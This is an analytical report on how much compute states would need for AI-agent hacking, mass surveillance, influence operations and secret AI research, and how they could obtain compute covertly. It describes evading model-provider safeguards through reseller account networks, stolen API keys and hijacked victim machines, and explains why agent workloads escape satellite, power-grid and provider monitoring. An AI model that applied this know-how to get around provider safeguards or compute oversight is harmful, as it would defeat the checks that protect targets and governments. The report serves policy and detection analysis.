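The formula fails when the same obstacle blocks every attempt. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* describes a test in which models tried to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks, with some of the browser's defences removed. Each model had five attempts at each of 50 flaws, or 250 in total. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and Opus 4.6 twice. According to the formula, 160 attempts with Opus 4.6 would have the same chance of at least one success as a single attempt with Mythos Preview. But Opus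 4.6 succeeded on at most two of the flaws, and its chance of success on many of the others may be zero.

Models with the same average success rate can benefit very differently from repeated attempts. Suppose a model solves 5% of a set of tasks when given 2 million tokens for each. Making 25 attempts at every task would solve about 72% of them if the model has a 5% chance on each, but still only 5% if it always solves the same tasks and never the rest. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) similarly concludes from a mathematical analysis that whether longer reasoning or repeated sampling works better depends on the difficulty of the task and the ability of the model.

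Small differences in how reliably models complete each step become large differences in success over a long operation. AISI's corporate network test has 32 steps. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete all of them in 72% of attempts, compared with 3% for an agent that is right 90% of the time and about one in 1,300 at 80%. The open-weight GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 on average, then stalled. AISI can't tell whether it lacked the technical skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

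If agents share what they learn, however, the formula is too pessimistic. Two agents found the key idea for the HAWK attack together, after one had wrongly dismissed it and the other had worked out how to use it. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a model that built on a different model's earlier progress on the same target, saving time and money. An agent with an 80% chance of success at each step needs about 1,300 tries to complete 32 steps if every failure sends it back to the start. If it can retry just the failed step, it needs about 40 attempts at individual steps in total.

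On some tasks, no weaker model has succeeded. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, tested models on 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. Mythos Preview gained full control of the engine with 21 of them, using up to six attempts per flaw. No other model did so in the same setup, although one succeeded with two flaws when it used its own developer's software. The gap was smaller on another test, which had 898 flaws and weaker defences. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of those and Opus 4.6 on 15. Weaker models might close more of that gap through repeated attempts.

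The hardest of AISI's simulated networks shows a similar jump between generations. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two newest OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A few failures don't rule out success, though. If GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%.

Many copies of a weaker model can replace a stronger one more easily in finding software flaws than in exploiting them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) concludes that Mythos Preview was a major advance in exploiting flaws, but that earlier models were already good at finding them. The startup AISLE says even small open-weight models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. But recognising a flaw in a selected piece of code is much easier than finding it among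 millions of lines, so AISLE's result probably overstates what small models could do on their own.

The need for secrecy can also limit how many times a state can try an attack. A state can test copied software in its own laboratory thousands of times without anyone noticing, but the first failure against a live target may alert the defender. Cheng and colleagues note that an attacker may get only one attempt. A low-compute model with a 1% chance of success is then of little use, however many copies the state can run.

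### When defenders search too

Software companies also use AI to find and fix flaws, which leaves fewer for states to exploit. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits through Project Glasswing, its programme to give selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview. That would pay for about a thousand searches the size of the HAWK project. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws disclosed by 21 notable organisations in May 2026 was 262% above their 2025 baseline. Much of the rise may be due to the extra spending rather than the better model.

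In a simple model of this race, each side finds a given flaw at a rate proportional to its spending. If the attacker spends *a* and the defender *d*, the attacker finds it first with probability

*a* / (*a* + *d*)

An attacker spending $10 million against a defender's $100 million would find 9% of the flaws first. If both spent ten times as much, they would find the flaws sooner, but the attacker's share would stay the same because it depends on the ratio between the two budgets.

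But an attacker may need only one flaw. If the software has 50 of them, the attacker in this example has a 99% chance of being the first to find at least one. With only five left, the chance falls to 38%. Being outspent therefore hurts an attacker most when the target's software is already well tested. The code library curl is one example of such software. Its maintainers had used several AI scanners before they tried Mythos Preview, which found only one minor flaw.

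In the model, finding a flaw counts as fixing it, which favours the defender. Ellis (2026), in *Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees*, argues that attackers can act at once while defenders wait for budgets and approvals, and that some old machines can't be updated without breaking other software. Ezra and Zhang (2026), in *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck*, describe a single operator who directed a few hundred agents against a print-management program. The operator used a cheap open-weight model and two flaws that had been public for four days, and broke into 395 organisations. Running 300 agents takes about 35 H100e by the central estimate for intrusion agents. More compute for finding flaws would not have helped the victims, because the flaws were already known.

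So far, the companies with early access seem to have kept ahead of attackers. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares them with Chinese and Russian technology companies that had no access. The companies with access more than doubled their disclosures of flaws relative to those without, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, while the number exploited didn't change. The exploitation figures cover only detected cases, so they can't rule out undetected use by intelligence services.

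Restricted access to models may therefore matter more than a shortage of chips. A state whose companies can't use the best models may have more undiscovered flaws in its own software, while its hackers face better-tested software abroad.

### Reading intercepted messages, calls and video

Reading intercepted communications takes little compute per item, but a large agency could collect billions of items a day. The estimates here use the processing rates of DeepSeek's 2025 servers, on which one H100e could process about 4,000 new tokens a second or generate 1,850. The volumes, and the rates for speech and images, are assumptions.

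Suppose an agency intercepts 10 billion text messages a day, averaging 50 tokens each, and a model writes a five-token label for each one. Many messages share a prompt, so the instructions add almost no compute. Reading the messages would take about 1,450 H100e and labelling them about 310, or roughly 1,800 in total. If the model also reasoned for 500 tokens about every message, the total would rise to about 33,000 H100e.

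An agency would not need to run a large model on every message, because a small model could discard most of them and pass on the rest. If it passed on one message in a thousand, the large model would have 10 million a day to examine. Giving it 10,000 tokens of context for each would take only about 290 H100e. Compute would then limit how carefully the agency reads, since the small model will miss messages whose meaning depends on context. Encryption may be a stricter limit, because no model can read messages that the agency can't decrypt.

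Processing phone calls would take more compute. A hundred million hours of speech a day would produce about 1.2 trillion tokens of transcripts, assuming 150 words a minute. Reading them would take about 3,500 H100e. If a chip can transcribe 500 hours of speech in an hour, transcription would take another 8,300, for a total of about 12,000, the same as the central estimate for 100,000 intrusion agents.

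Video takes far more compute. If a model turns each second of video into 300 tokens, one H100e can process about 13 feeds. Watching a million cameras around the clock would take about 75,000 H100e, more than ChinaTalk's guess for all the AI compute that Chinese security agencies and industrial systems use. Analyzing one frame a minute instead of one a second would cut this to about 1,250 H100e but miss most brief events. An agency short of chips could still watch a few thousand important feeds closely, so the shortage would mostly limit indiscriminate surveillance.

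### Talking to tens of millions of people

Talking to 50 million people as often as the dating-app personas talked to their 25,000 would take 2,000 times as much compute. With the same assumptions about message length, that is about 3,400 H100e on average, or 17,000 to handle evenings five times as busy as the average.

Sending 50 million people one tailored message each would take almost no compute. With 3,000 tokens of background and a 200-token reply per message, the work would occupy only 18 H100e for four weeks. Even if agents first spent a million tokens researching each recipient, with most of the input cached, the work would need only about 650 H100e over the same period.

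A state would run out of accounts long before it ran out of chips. At the dating network's ratio of personas to people, reaching 50 million people would take more than 9 million fake profiles. The largest political network in Anthropic's report had about a thousand accounts. The state would also need people to respond, and getting responses was already the main difficulty for much smaller influence operations.

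Compute could limit operations that use live video. Suppose a state generated the faces and voices for video calls, which the dating studio left to real people, and called each of 50 million people for ten minutes a day. On average, about 350,000 calls would be in progress at once. If each call used a whole H100e, which is only a guess, the operation would take 19% of the chips in China. Better video models could lower this share considerably.

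### Secret AI research

AI research uses the most compute because the agents need chips for experiments as well as for their own inference. Running 10,000 agents takes about 1,200 H100e by the central estimate. If each agent also ran one experiment a week that used 1,000 H100e-hours, the experiments would occupy another 60,000 H100e.

Dean expects the same imbalance at a leading company. In the forecast for early 2027, the company has 7 million H100e and uses 6% of them to run research agents and 14% for experiments. By late 2027 it has 15 million and uses 35% for experiments, but still only 6% for agents. Dean keeps the agents' share at 6% because the company would already have plenty of research labour but too little compute to test its ideas.

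A secret project that matched the early-2027 company in agents and experiments would need about 1.4 million H100e, more than three quarters of the chips in China. Training the models would take another 2.1 million. This forecast dates from April 2025 and assumes very rapid progress, so its proportions are more reliable than its exact numbers.

A national project could be larger still. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates that the United States could assemble the equivalent of about 27 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2027. The estimate extrapolates from Nvidia's revenue and the American share of the world's AI compute, and implies spending about $230 billion a year on hardware. NASA's share of national income at the peak of the Apollo programme would be worth a similar amount today, about $244 billion a year. The chips would draw 7.4 gigawatts,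 more than New York City uses on average.

A state could learn something by running a much smaller laboratory. Dean estimates that OpenAI used an average of only 10,000 H100s for experiments in 2024. A secret team with that many could adapt open-weight models for espionage or test new methods at small scale. But it would be competing with companies whose compute keeps growing. Dean expects the leading company's stock of compute to grow 3.4-fold a year, so a project with a tenth as much would have what the leader had almost two years earlier. The project could partly make up the difference by copying published methods or stealing unpublished ones.

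### Where scarcity would bite first

The table ranks the operations by the share of the 1.8 million H100e in China that each would use. The order depends on the assumed size of each operation. For example, video surveillance would move to second place if it covered 10 million cameras.

| Operation | H100e | Share of chips in China | What would probably run short first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents and experiments on the scale of a leading AI company in early 2027 | 1.4 million | 78% | Chips |
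| Live video calls with 50 million people | 350,000 | 19% | Chips or accounts |
| 100,000 HAWK-sized searches a year | 106,000 | 6% | Worthwhile targets |
| Watching a million video feeds | 75,000 | 4% | Chips |
| Reasoning about 10 billion messages a day | 33,000 | 2% | Readable messages |
| Transcribing and reading 100 million hours of calls a day | 12,000 | 0.7% | Access to calls |
| Written conversations with 50 million people | 3,400 | 0.2% | Accounts and willing listeners |
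| Labelling 10 billion messages a day | 1,800 | 0.1% | Readable messages |
| 1,000 HAWK-sized searches a year | 1,100 | 0.06% | People to check results |
| 300 agents attacking through known flaws | 35 | 0.002% | Unpatched targets |

A state with 10,000 H100e would reach its limit much sooner. It could label the messages and hold the written conversations, but not process all the calls. As inference takes less compute, the state will be able to run more of these operations. This will help it much less with frontier AI research, because its rivals will be able to run more experiments too.

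## How can a state use compute that it does not own?

A state that is short of chips can rent them from a foreign cloud company, buy access to a model through a reseller, steal someone else's access, or run a model on computers it has broken into. Renting offers by far the most capacity. Chinese companies probably rent at least 670,000 H100e abroad, and 1% of that could run about 56,000 intrusion agents. The largest known covert use of an AI provider was equivalent to at least 600 agents and perhaps several thousand. The reported operations that used stolen access or hijacked machines were smaller.

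### Renting chips abroad

For years, Chinese companies could legally use chips they could not buy by renting them abroad. The United States prohibited sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to Chinese customers and reportedly limited each customer to 75,000 H200s, but set no limit on renting either chip (King, 2026, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*).

The known deals involve far more chips than a covert operation would need. Carnegie Endowment reports that Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s through a Japanese provider. INF Tech, another Chinese company, rented 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to Introl's *Remote Access Security Act*. In the central case, 5,000 intrusion agents need 234 GB300s, so even the smaller deal involved about ten times as many chips of the same generation.

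These customers are companies that train and sell AI models. But Carnegie also counts at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities that sought restricted American technology through cloud services in other countries. That count doesn't establish how many got it or what they wanted it for.

ChinaTalk estimates about a million H100e. Among the known projects in that estimate, the largest uncertainty is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves ByteDance and the American company Oracle. King gives a much wider range than ChinaTalk, from 670,000 to 9 million H100e.

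The top of King's range is the total amount of compute available to rent. King starts with the 20 million H100e sold from 2022 to 2025, then subtracts sales to China and to companies that don't rent out chips, which leaves about 16 million. Subtracting the compute that American AI developers have reserved leaves 11 million, and King's final figure is 9 million. Chinese companies would be using that much only if they rented every available chip.

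The bottom of the range is based on rentals that journalists and companies have disclosed. King thinks the true figure is probably close to the bottom if the reports are accurate. The two estimates therefore agree more closely than their ranges suggest, but they are not independent because both rely on press reports about many of the same projects.

ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their compute serves companies based in China, and none would answer. King is not aware of any provider that shares the figure with the American government. Smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI chips are even harder to assess. ChinaTalk heard many accounts of Chinese customers persistently asking these companies for access, but could not tell how many had agreed.

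The US government doesn't seem to know how much compute Chinese AI companies rent abroad. In August 2026, a US agency was still mapping how these companies rent Nvidia chips abroad, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department gave no figure for the compute involved when it announced a rule against the practice in November.

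This uncertainty matters a great deal for estimates of how many models China can train, but much less for estimates of how many agents it can run. Even at the bottom of King's range, 100,000 intrusion agents would use less than 2% of the rented chips in the central case.

Rented chips are also a dependable source of compute. Carnegie reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of the planned capacity in Southeast Asia under contracts of five to seven years, while the kind of operation estimated earlier lasts four weeks. The cloud company can see the contract and the payments, but it normally can't see the prompts.

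Changes in the law are the main threat to this supply. Under the November rule, suppliers need a licence to provide more than a certain amount of compute to companies headquartered in China or in other countries under American arms embargoes. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "aggregate TPP" and says that data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence. That period ends on 17 February 2027. SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

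TPP, or total processing performance, is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a TPP of about 16,000, so the threshold is roughly 750 H100e, which could run about 6,300 intrusion agents in the central case. If the threshold applies to the chips that such customers rent rather than to the whole data centre, an operation with 5,000 agents would fall below it. The rule is aimed at companies that train large models, which need far more chips.

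SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers may respond by training their models at home and running them abroad. They would then use the chips they still rent for inference, the same kind of computing that agents need.

### Buying access through resellers

Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, Russia or Iran, so customers there often buy access from proxy resellers, which hold large numbers of accounts under false names or other people's names. The studio behind the dating apps got its access this way.

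State institutions use resellers too. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could also have had military uses. One reseller's account served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days.

The best evidence of how much compute a customer can covertly draw from a provider comes from distillation, the training of one model on another's output. Anthropic accuses several Chinese companies of distilling Claude without permission through networks of fraudulent accounts. These are commercial companies seeking training data, not spy services, but their campaigns show how much traffic such accounts can carry.

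An exchange is one request to the model and its response. Each daily average in the table is the total divided by the number of days in the period.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million | More than 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 | 5,380 in one network |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 | Not published |
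| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 | 273 over ten days |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 | More than 1,500 |

Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, which is about 35 a second, or 860 a day for each account. Anthropic doesn't say how many tokens an exchange contained, so converting the traffic into a number of agents requires an assumption about the length of an exchange. The next table uses the intrusion agents from the earlier estimate, which write 25 tokens a second on average.

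| Output tokens per exchange (assumed) | Tokens per second at Alibaba's peak | Equivalent number of agents |
|---|---|---|
| 444, the median for programming agents | 15,000 | 620 |
| 2,000 | 69,000 | 2,800 |
| 5,000 | 174,000 | 6,900 |

Alibaba's prompts made Claude write out its reasoning before each answer, so the responses were probably long, and 2,000 tokens is a reasonable guess. But an agent can't replace several short steps with one long answer. The safest estimate is about 620 intrusion agents, because each makes a request about every 18 seconds and 35 requests a second can support no more than that, however long the responses are.

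Over the whole three-month campaign, Alibaba got about 300 billion tokens of output, at 2,000 tokens per exchange. The 5,000-agent operation would generate that many in four weeks, but Alibaba made only 22% as many requests as the agents would.

The same access could run many more agents if their work were less demanding. The dating-app personas each sent 36 messages a day, so Alibaba's peak traffic could have supported about 83,000 of them.

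A spy service might not be able to draw as much compute this way. Requests for programming help, one of the things Alibaba wanted, look like those of millions of legitimate customers, while an intrusion agent's requests are more likely to set off a provider's safeguards. Interruptions also do more damage to an intrusion than to the collection of training data. A company loses one training example when an exchange fails, but a spy service that loses its accounts during a break-in may have to abandon the operation.

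Safeguards can limit the choice of model, as they did in Zhipu's campaign. Zhipu's researchers wanted to copy the cyber skills of Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model. After the safeguards degraded their results, they switched to the older Opus 4.6 and to another American company's leading model, which they considered less well protected. A state that gains access to a provider's system through a reseller may therefore still not get the abilities it most wants.

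However, the campaigns were hard to stop. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second group. Some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Resellers evidently serve several large customers at once, so adding the campaigns together wouldn't give a reliable figure for what one state could use. Sharing accounts would also make a spy service's requests harder to identify.

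These figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses, and only Anthropic has the full logs. China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports that Moonshot has denied that the performance of its Kimi K3 model came from distillation. Moonshot made that denial before Anthropic's report, in response to a separate accusation by Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, that it had distilled Fable.

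Anthropic's totals also include only activity that it detected and could attribute. A smaller customer that attracted less attention could have continued for longer without being counted.

Using a reseller exposes an operation to more people than buying access directly, because both the provider and the reseller can read the prompts. Some resellers save their customers' conversations and sell them to AI companies. SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, used such purchased conversations for distillation. Anthropic also says that MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company, probably to collect conversations for training.

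Other resellers don't deliver what they sell. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group advertised cheap access to Claude, but sent its customers' requests to a different model and stole their account credentials.

Even a customer who avoids American models may end up using one. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had silently forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude. One customer, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, was using what looked like Moonshot's Kimi to analyse surveillance footage of a single person. The data included video from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. A request forwarded by DeepSeek exposed working credentials for a Russian government database. An agency that buys access from a domestic company can therefore unknowingly reveal its work to a foreign one.

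### Using stolen keys

An API key is a code that a customer's software sends with each request so the provider knows whom to charge. Anyone who steals a key can use the provider's chips at the customer's expense. Anthropic says a stolen key gives an attacker "loot", "compute" and "cover", because the attacker can resell it or use it to run agents whose activity appears under the owner's name.

Anthropic's longest examples of stolen key use lasted several weeks. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding ransoms, used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. The French-speaking activist who targeted European politics ran an entire month-long campaign on stolen keys. These cases don't involve states, but a state's hackers could use stolen keys in the same way.

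Attackers can send many requests through a key in a short time. According to Shivam (2026), CrowdStrike's 2026 threat report describes a case in which attackers made nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes through a company's hijacked AI access, almost 50 times Alibaba's peak rate. But the 5,000 intrusion agents would make that many requests in about 12 minutes, so such a burst is weak evidence of what an attacker could sustain for four weeks.

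Victims' bills are a better guide to how much compute attackers can steal. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) reports that LLMjacking has cost victims hundreds of thousands of dollars in fraudulent cloud charges. At Opus 5's list prices, $300,000 would pay for about 39 intrusion agents for four weeks. Running 5,000 agents for that long would take nearly 130 victims with bills of that size, and the attackers would have to keep finding new victims as owners noticed the charges and cancelled their keys.

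A state that uses stolen accounts would also have to compete with other thieves. SecurityBrief, citing Google's research, reports that the average price of stolen AI accounts on underground markets has more than doubled this year. Criminals and resellers want the same keys, and resellers often use a key until its allowance runs out. The price rise suggests that demand is growing faster than supply, although it could also reflect the higher value of newer models.

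A key hides who is sending the requests, but the provider can still see what they contain. In the cases above, Anthropic reconstructed much of what the attackers had done. A spy service might accept that exposure if it cared more about deniability than about keeping its methods secret.

### Running a model on a victim's machines

An attacker can avoid the provider by installing an open-weight model on computers it has broken into. In September 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described a suspected case involving UNC6508, a group linked to China that has spied on academic, medical and military research institutions in North America.

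According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), the group is suspected of running open-weight models inside cloud systems it had compromised, which kept its prompts away from the companies that monitor commercial APIs. SiliconANGLE does not report how many chips the group used, how long the activity lasted or how it ended. The case shows that attackers have probably tried this method, but not how much compute it gave them.

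The group's earlier record suggests that a hidden model could run for a long time. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) reports that some of the group's intrusions went undetected for more than a year. Google later disrupted infrastructure connected to that campaign and notified the victims. A hidden model is easier to notice than a hidden login, however, because it keeps expensive chips busy.

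Research institutions are better places than most to hide such work. Ticong warns that unauthorised AI workloads may be easy to overlook there because these institutions already use a lot of computing power. At the rental price assumed earlier, a server with eight GB300s costs about $900 a day, which a large university might not notice for some time. Running all 234 chips in the central case at one institution would cost $26,000 a day. To spread them out, the attacker would need about 30 such servers in different places.

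Many victims won't have suitable hardware. Eight B300s could run about 170 intrusion agents if they performed as well as the GB300s in vLLM's tests. But a server with eight H100s has only 640 gigabytes of memory, too little for DeepSeek V4 Pro's parameters, which take up 800 gigabytes. An attacker using that server would need a smaller and usually weaker model.

An attacker who controls a victim's cloud account can order better machines instead of using the existing ones. SiliconANGLE reports that in April an attacker used a stolen access token to set up powerful GPU machines at a victim's expense. But new machines appear on the victim's bill, and the cloud company can see them.

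Attackers can also use a victim's systems to disguise their activity without running the model there. In another of Google's cases, criminals broke into an organisation's cloud and set up agents that compromised thousands of credentials in less than six hours. The traffic looked legitimate because it came from the victim's addresses.

### Comparing the sources

The table estimates how many intrusion agents each source could run, where the evidence allows. The figures for stolen keys and victims' machines are illustrative, because nobody has published the total capacity attackers have obtained from them.

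| Source | Capacity | Reliability | Model quality | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rented cloud | About 56,000 agents on 1% of King's low estimate | Contracts last for years, but new rules can end them | Any open-weight model | The cloud company knows the customer's stated identity and the number of chips |
| Proxy resellers | 620 to 6,900 agents at Alibaba's peak | Bans interrupt access, and some resellers cheat | Closed models, with the strongest safeguards on the best ones | The provider and the reseller can both read the prompts |
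| Stolen keys | 39 agents for four weeks per $300,000 charged to a victim | Weeks for each key in the longest known cases | Whatever the victim pays for | The provider can read the prompts, and the victim sees the bill |
| Victims' machines | About 170 agents on eight B300s | Lasts until the victim notices | Open-weight models that fit the hardware | Mainly the victim, and its cloud company if it has one |

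A Chinese spy service would gain little from these sources, since 10,000 agents would use less than 0.1% of the chips already in China. The exception is access to closed models, which may be why state-linked groups keep using Claude despite the risk that Anthropic will catch them.

A state with only 1,000 H100s would gain far more from outside compute. It could run about 900 intrusion agents on those chips. Reseller accounts that carried as much traffic as Alibaba's would add at least 620 more, on a better model, but would cost about $170,000 a day at Opus 5's list prices. Renting 234 GB300s would add 5,000 agents for about $26,000 a day, but the state would have to find a cloud company that was willing to serve it or didn't know who the customer was.

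## Who could see a large agent operation running?

The company that runs the model and the organisations under attack are the most likely to notice a large agent operation. Satellites and electricity meters can reveal a big training run but would almost certainly not reveal the agents. A state that runs an open-weight model on its own chips has to worry mainly about being noticed by its targets and foreign spies, and if it borrows compute, it also has to worry about a company abroad.

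A large agent operation can draw far less power than a large training run. In the central estimate, 5,000 intrusion agents run on 234 GB300s and draw about half a megawatt. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that training a model with 10^27 operations in two years would take about 20,000 H100s, which would draw 32 megawatts including cooling.

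### Satellites

Satellites find data centres mostly by their cooling equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites reliably detect sites above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100e. A site with 1,000 H100e can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100e fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

In one test, an image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four below it, which had capacities of 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Running 5,000 agents would take a similar amount of power, an estimated 0.2 to 3.5 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the 10-megawatt threshold comes from a single open study, so intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

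Satellite images also can't show what the chips in a building are doing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* uses satellite images and permits to track 13 large American sites, which together hold about 2.5 million H100e. The 5,000 agents need about 590 H100e, or 0.3% of the average site's capacity. A state that already has such sites could run the agents there without building anything new that a satellite could detect.

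### The load on a 100-megawatt data centre

*Beyond Scalar Flexibility* (2026) reconstructs the electrical load of a fleet of 155,410 AI chips, which averaged 56 megawatts. The gap between the highest and lowest hour of the day averaged 6.1% of that load. If the agents ran in a data centre that drew 100 megawatts on average, the same percentage would be a gap of 6.1 megawatts.

| Work | Megawatts | Share of the site's load | Compared with the daily swing |
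|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 agents, central case | 0.5 | 0.5% | 8% |
| 5,000 agents, high case | 3.5 | 3.5% | 57% |
| 100,000 agents, central case | 10 | 10% | 160% |
| Training on 20,000 H100s | 32 | 32% | 520% |

Other data centres vary much more. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) simulates a small inference data centre with request patterns from Microsoft's cloud. At 60% utilization, the standard deviation of its load was 28% of the average. If the 100-megawatt site varied that much, even the training run's power draw would be only slightly larger than one standard deviation. *Forecasting Data Center Load for Operations* (Markovic, 2025) reports measured loads that fell by 58% in one hour and 68% in two.

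Agents that work around the clock add a constant load, which raises the average, but normal growth could hide that rise from an observer. The fleet in *Beyond Scalar Flexibility* grew from 46 to 64 megawatts in six months, or about 0.7 megawatts a week, which is more than the 5,000 agents draw in the central case. And if the agents take over chips already serving customers, the site's load hardly changes.

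### Electricity records

A small cluster is easier to spot if it has its own meter. Parshall estimates that 16 H100s and their cooling draw 26 kilowatts, about as much as 20 American homes. Utilities already find smaller loads. Sacramento's utility gave police lists of customers who averaged more than 3.8 kilowatts. In British Columbia, where cannabis growers were stealing roughly 20 to 40 kilowatts per site, the utility compared readings along its power lines and cut the annual theft by more than 80%.

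A cluster that runs constantly also has an unusual pattern of electricity use. Of 796 measured buildings that averaged 50 kilowatts or more, only six typically drew more than 90% of their monthly peak. By this test, a cluster running the 5,000 agents would stand out if it had its own building.

The chips would be much harder to find if they shared an electricity meter with a larger customer. Parshall counts fewer than a thousand American sites where 2,048 H100s, which draw 3.3 megawatts, could run without obviously changing the electricity bill. Inspectors would need about 660 random inspections to have a 95% chance of finding one such cluster, and Parshall spreads these over two years. At that pace, they would make fewer than 30 visits during a four-week operation.

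These methods also depend on honestly reported grid data. A government could use them to find an unauthorised cluster on its own territory, but a government hiding an operation at home would be very unlikely to share its readings with others.

### Why inference is harder to recognise than training

During AI training, chips draw high power while they calculate and less while they exchange results, in a cycle that repeats about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, show that a meter outside the operator's control could detect this cycle if it took at least two readings a second. In simulations, their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It still detected at least 87% of runs observed for a day when operators used the most effective disguise the researchers found, which made training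 take roughly two to four times as much compute. They have not yet tested the method on a real multi-chip site.

Inference has no such rhythm, because the server adds and removes requests at every step. *Smoothing the Ramp, Not the Peak* (2026) contrasts the synchronised, megawatt-scale power swings of training with the mixture of short and long prompts in inference. Kimpson and colleagues' tests treat inference as the innocent activity that a dishonest operator claims to be doing, so their detector would not flag an agent operation.

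An inspector with close access to the chips would still have trouble identifying covert agents. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) put a probe on the power supply of a single H200 and distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. But the inspector would have to distinguish one kind of inference from another. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) cites a method that identifies inference workloads with 87 to 93% accuracy, but that method adds at least 1,200% to the processing time. Identifying the model wouldn't be enough either, because the same model can write a sales email or a phishing email.

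Inference is also easier than training to split across sites. Newer methods can spread training over several sites, but each site needs a full copy of the model and has to exchange updates with the others. Separate groups of chips running agents don't need to communicate with each other.

The timing of the work might still help reveal an operation. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) notes that inference demand follows users' daily and weekly routines. Agents working around the clock would create steadier demand, which could stand out at a small dedicated site. But a few hundred chips running these agents would barely change the pattern of demand at a large commercial service.

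### Chip sellers and cloud companies

A chip seller would see an order for about 30 eight-chip servers to run the 5,000 agents, compared with 2,500 servers for the training run. A state that already has the chips would not need to order any.

Sales records can't account for every chip either. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace many of the rest but would still leave around a million unaccounted for. The 234 chips in the central case are about 0.02% of that million.

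Estimates of how much compute known owners have are just as coarse. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 between 1.25 and 2.19 million H100e. The difference between those two figures is almost 80 times the compute that 100,000 intrusion agents need in the central case.

A cloud company knows more than a chip seller because it can also see how busy its chips are. Ansari observes that customers who train models tend to be large, identifiable companies that commit to long jobs. But a customer who pays about $0.7 million to run an open-weight model on 234 chips for four weeks could be any company with a popular chatbot.

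The data traffic wouldn't look unusual either. The 5,000 agents together take about 280 steps a second. Even if each agent sent its whole prompt at every step, at about four bytes a token, the total would be about 1.3 gigabits a second, or roughly the traffic of 250 high-definition video streams.

### Model providers

A model provider can read what the agents are doing, so it doesn't need to infer anything from power use or chip counts. The prompts can reveal even an operation with only eight agents.

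An operation of 5,000 agents would also stand out because it would make about 24 million requests a day, eight times Alibaba's peak during its covert use of Claude. Resellers can spread such traffic over thousands of accounts, as they did for Alibaba, but the provider can still read the text each account sends. Other model providers would see no sign of the training run unless its developer collected training data from their models.

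According to Just Security, Anthropic discovered and stopped the 2025 campaign against roughly 30 targets only because the hackers had used a proprietary model. Other defenders might have caught some of it. Lawfare reports that sceptics thought the hackers' open-source tools should have been relatively easy to detect, but it considers the system that coordinated the tools the real innovation. A defender who recognises a tool in one network can't tell from that alone that the same agents are at work in the other targets' networks.

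### Victims and network operators

Victims see the intrusion itself, wherever the model runs. A training run sends them nothing.

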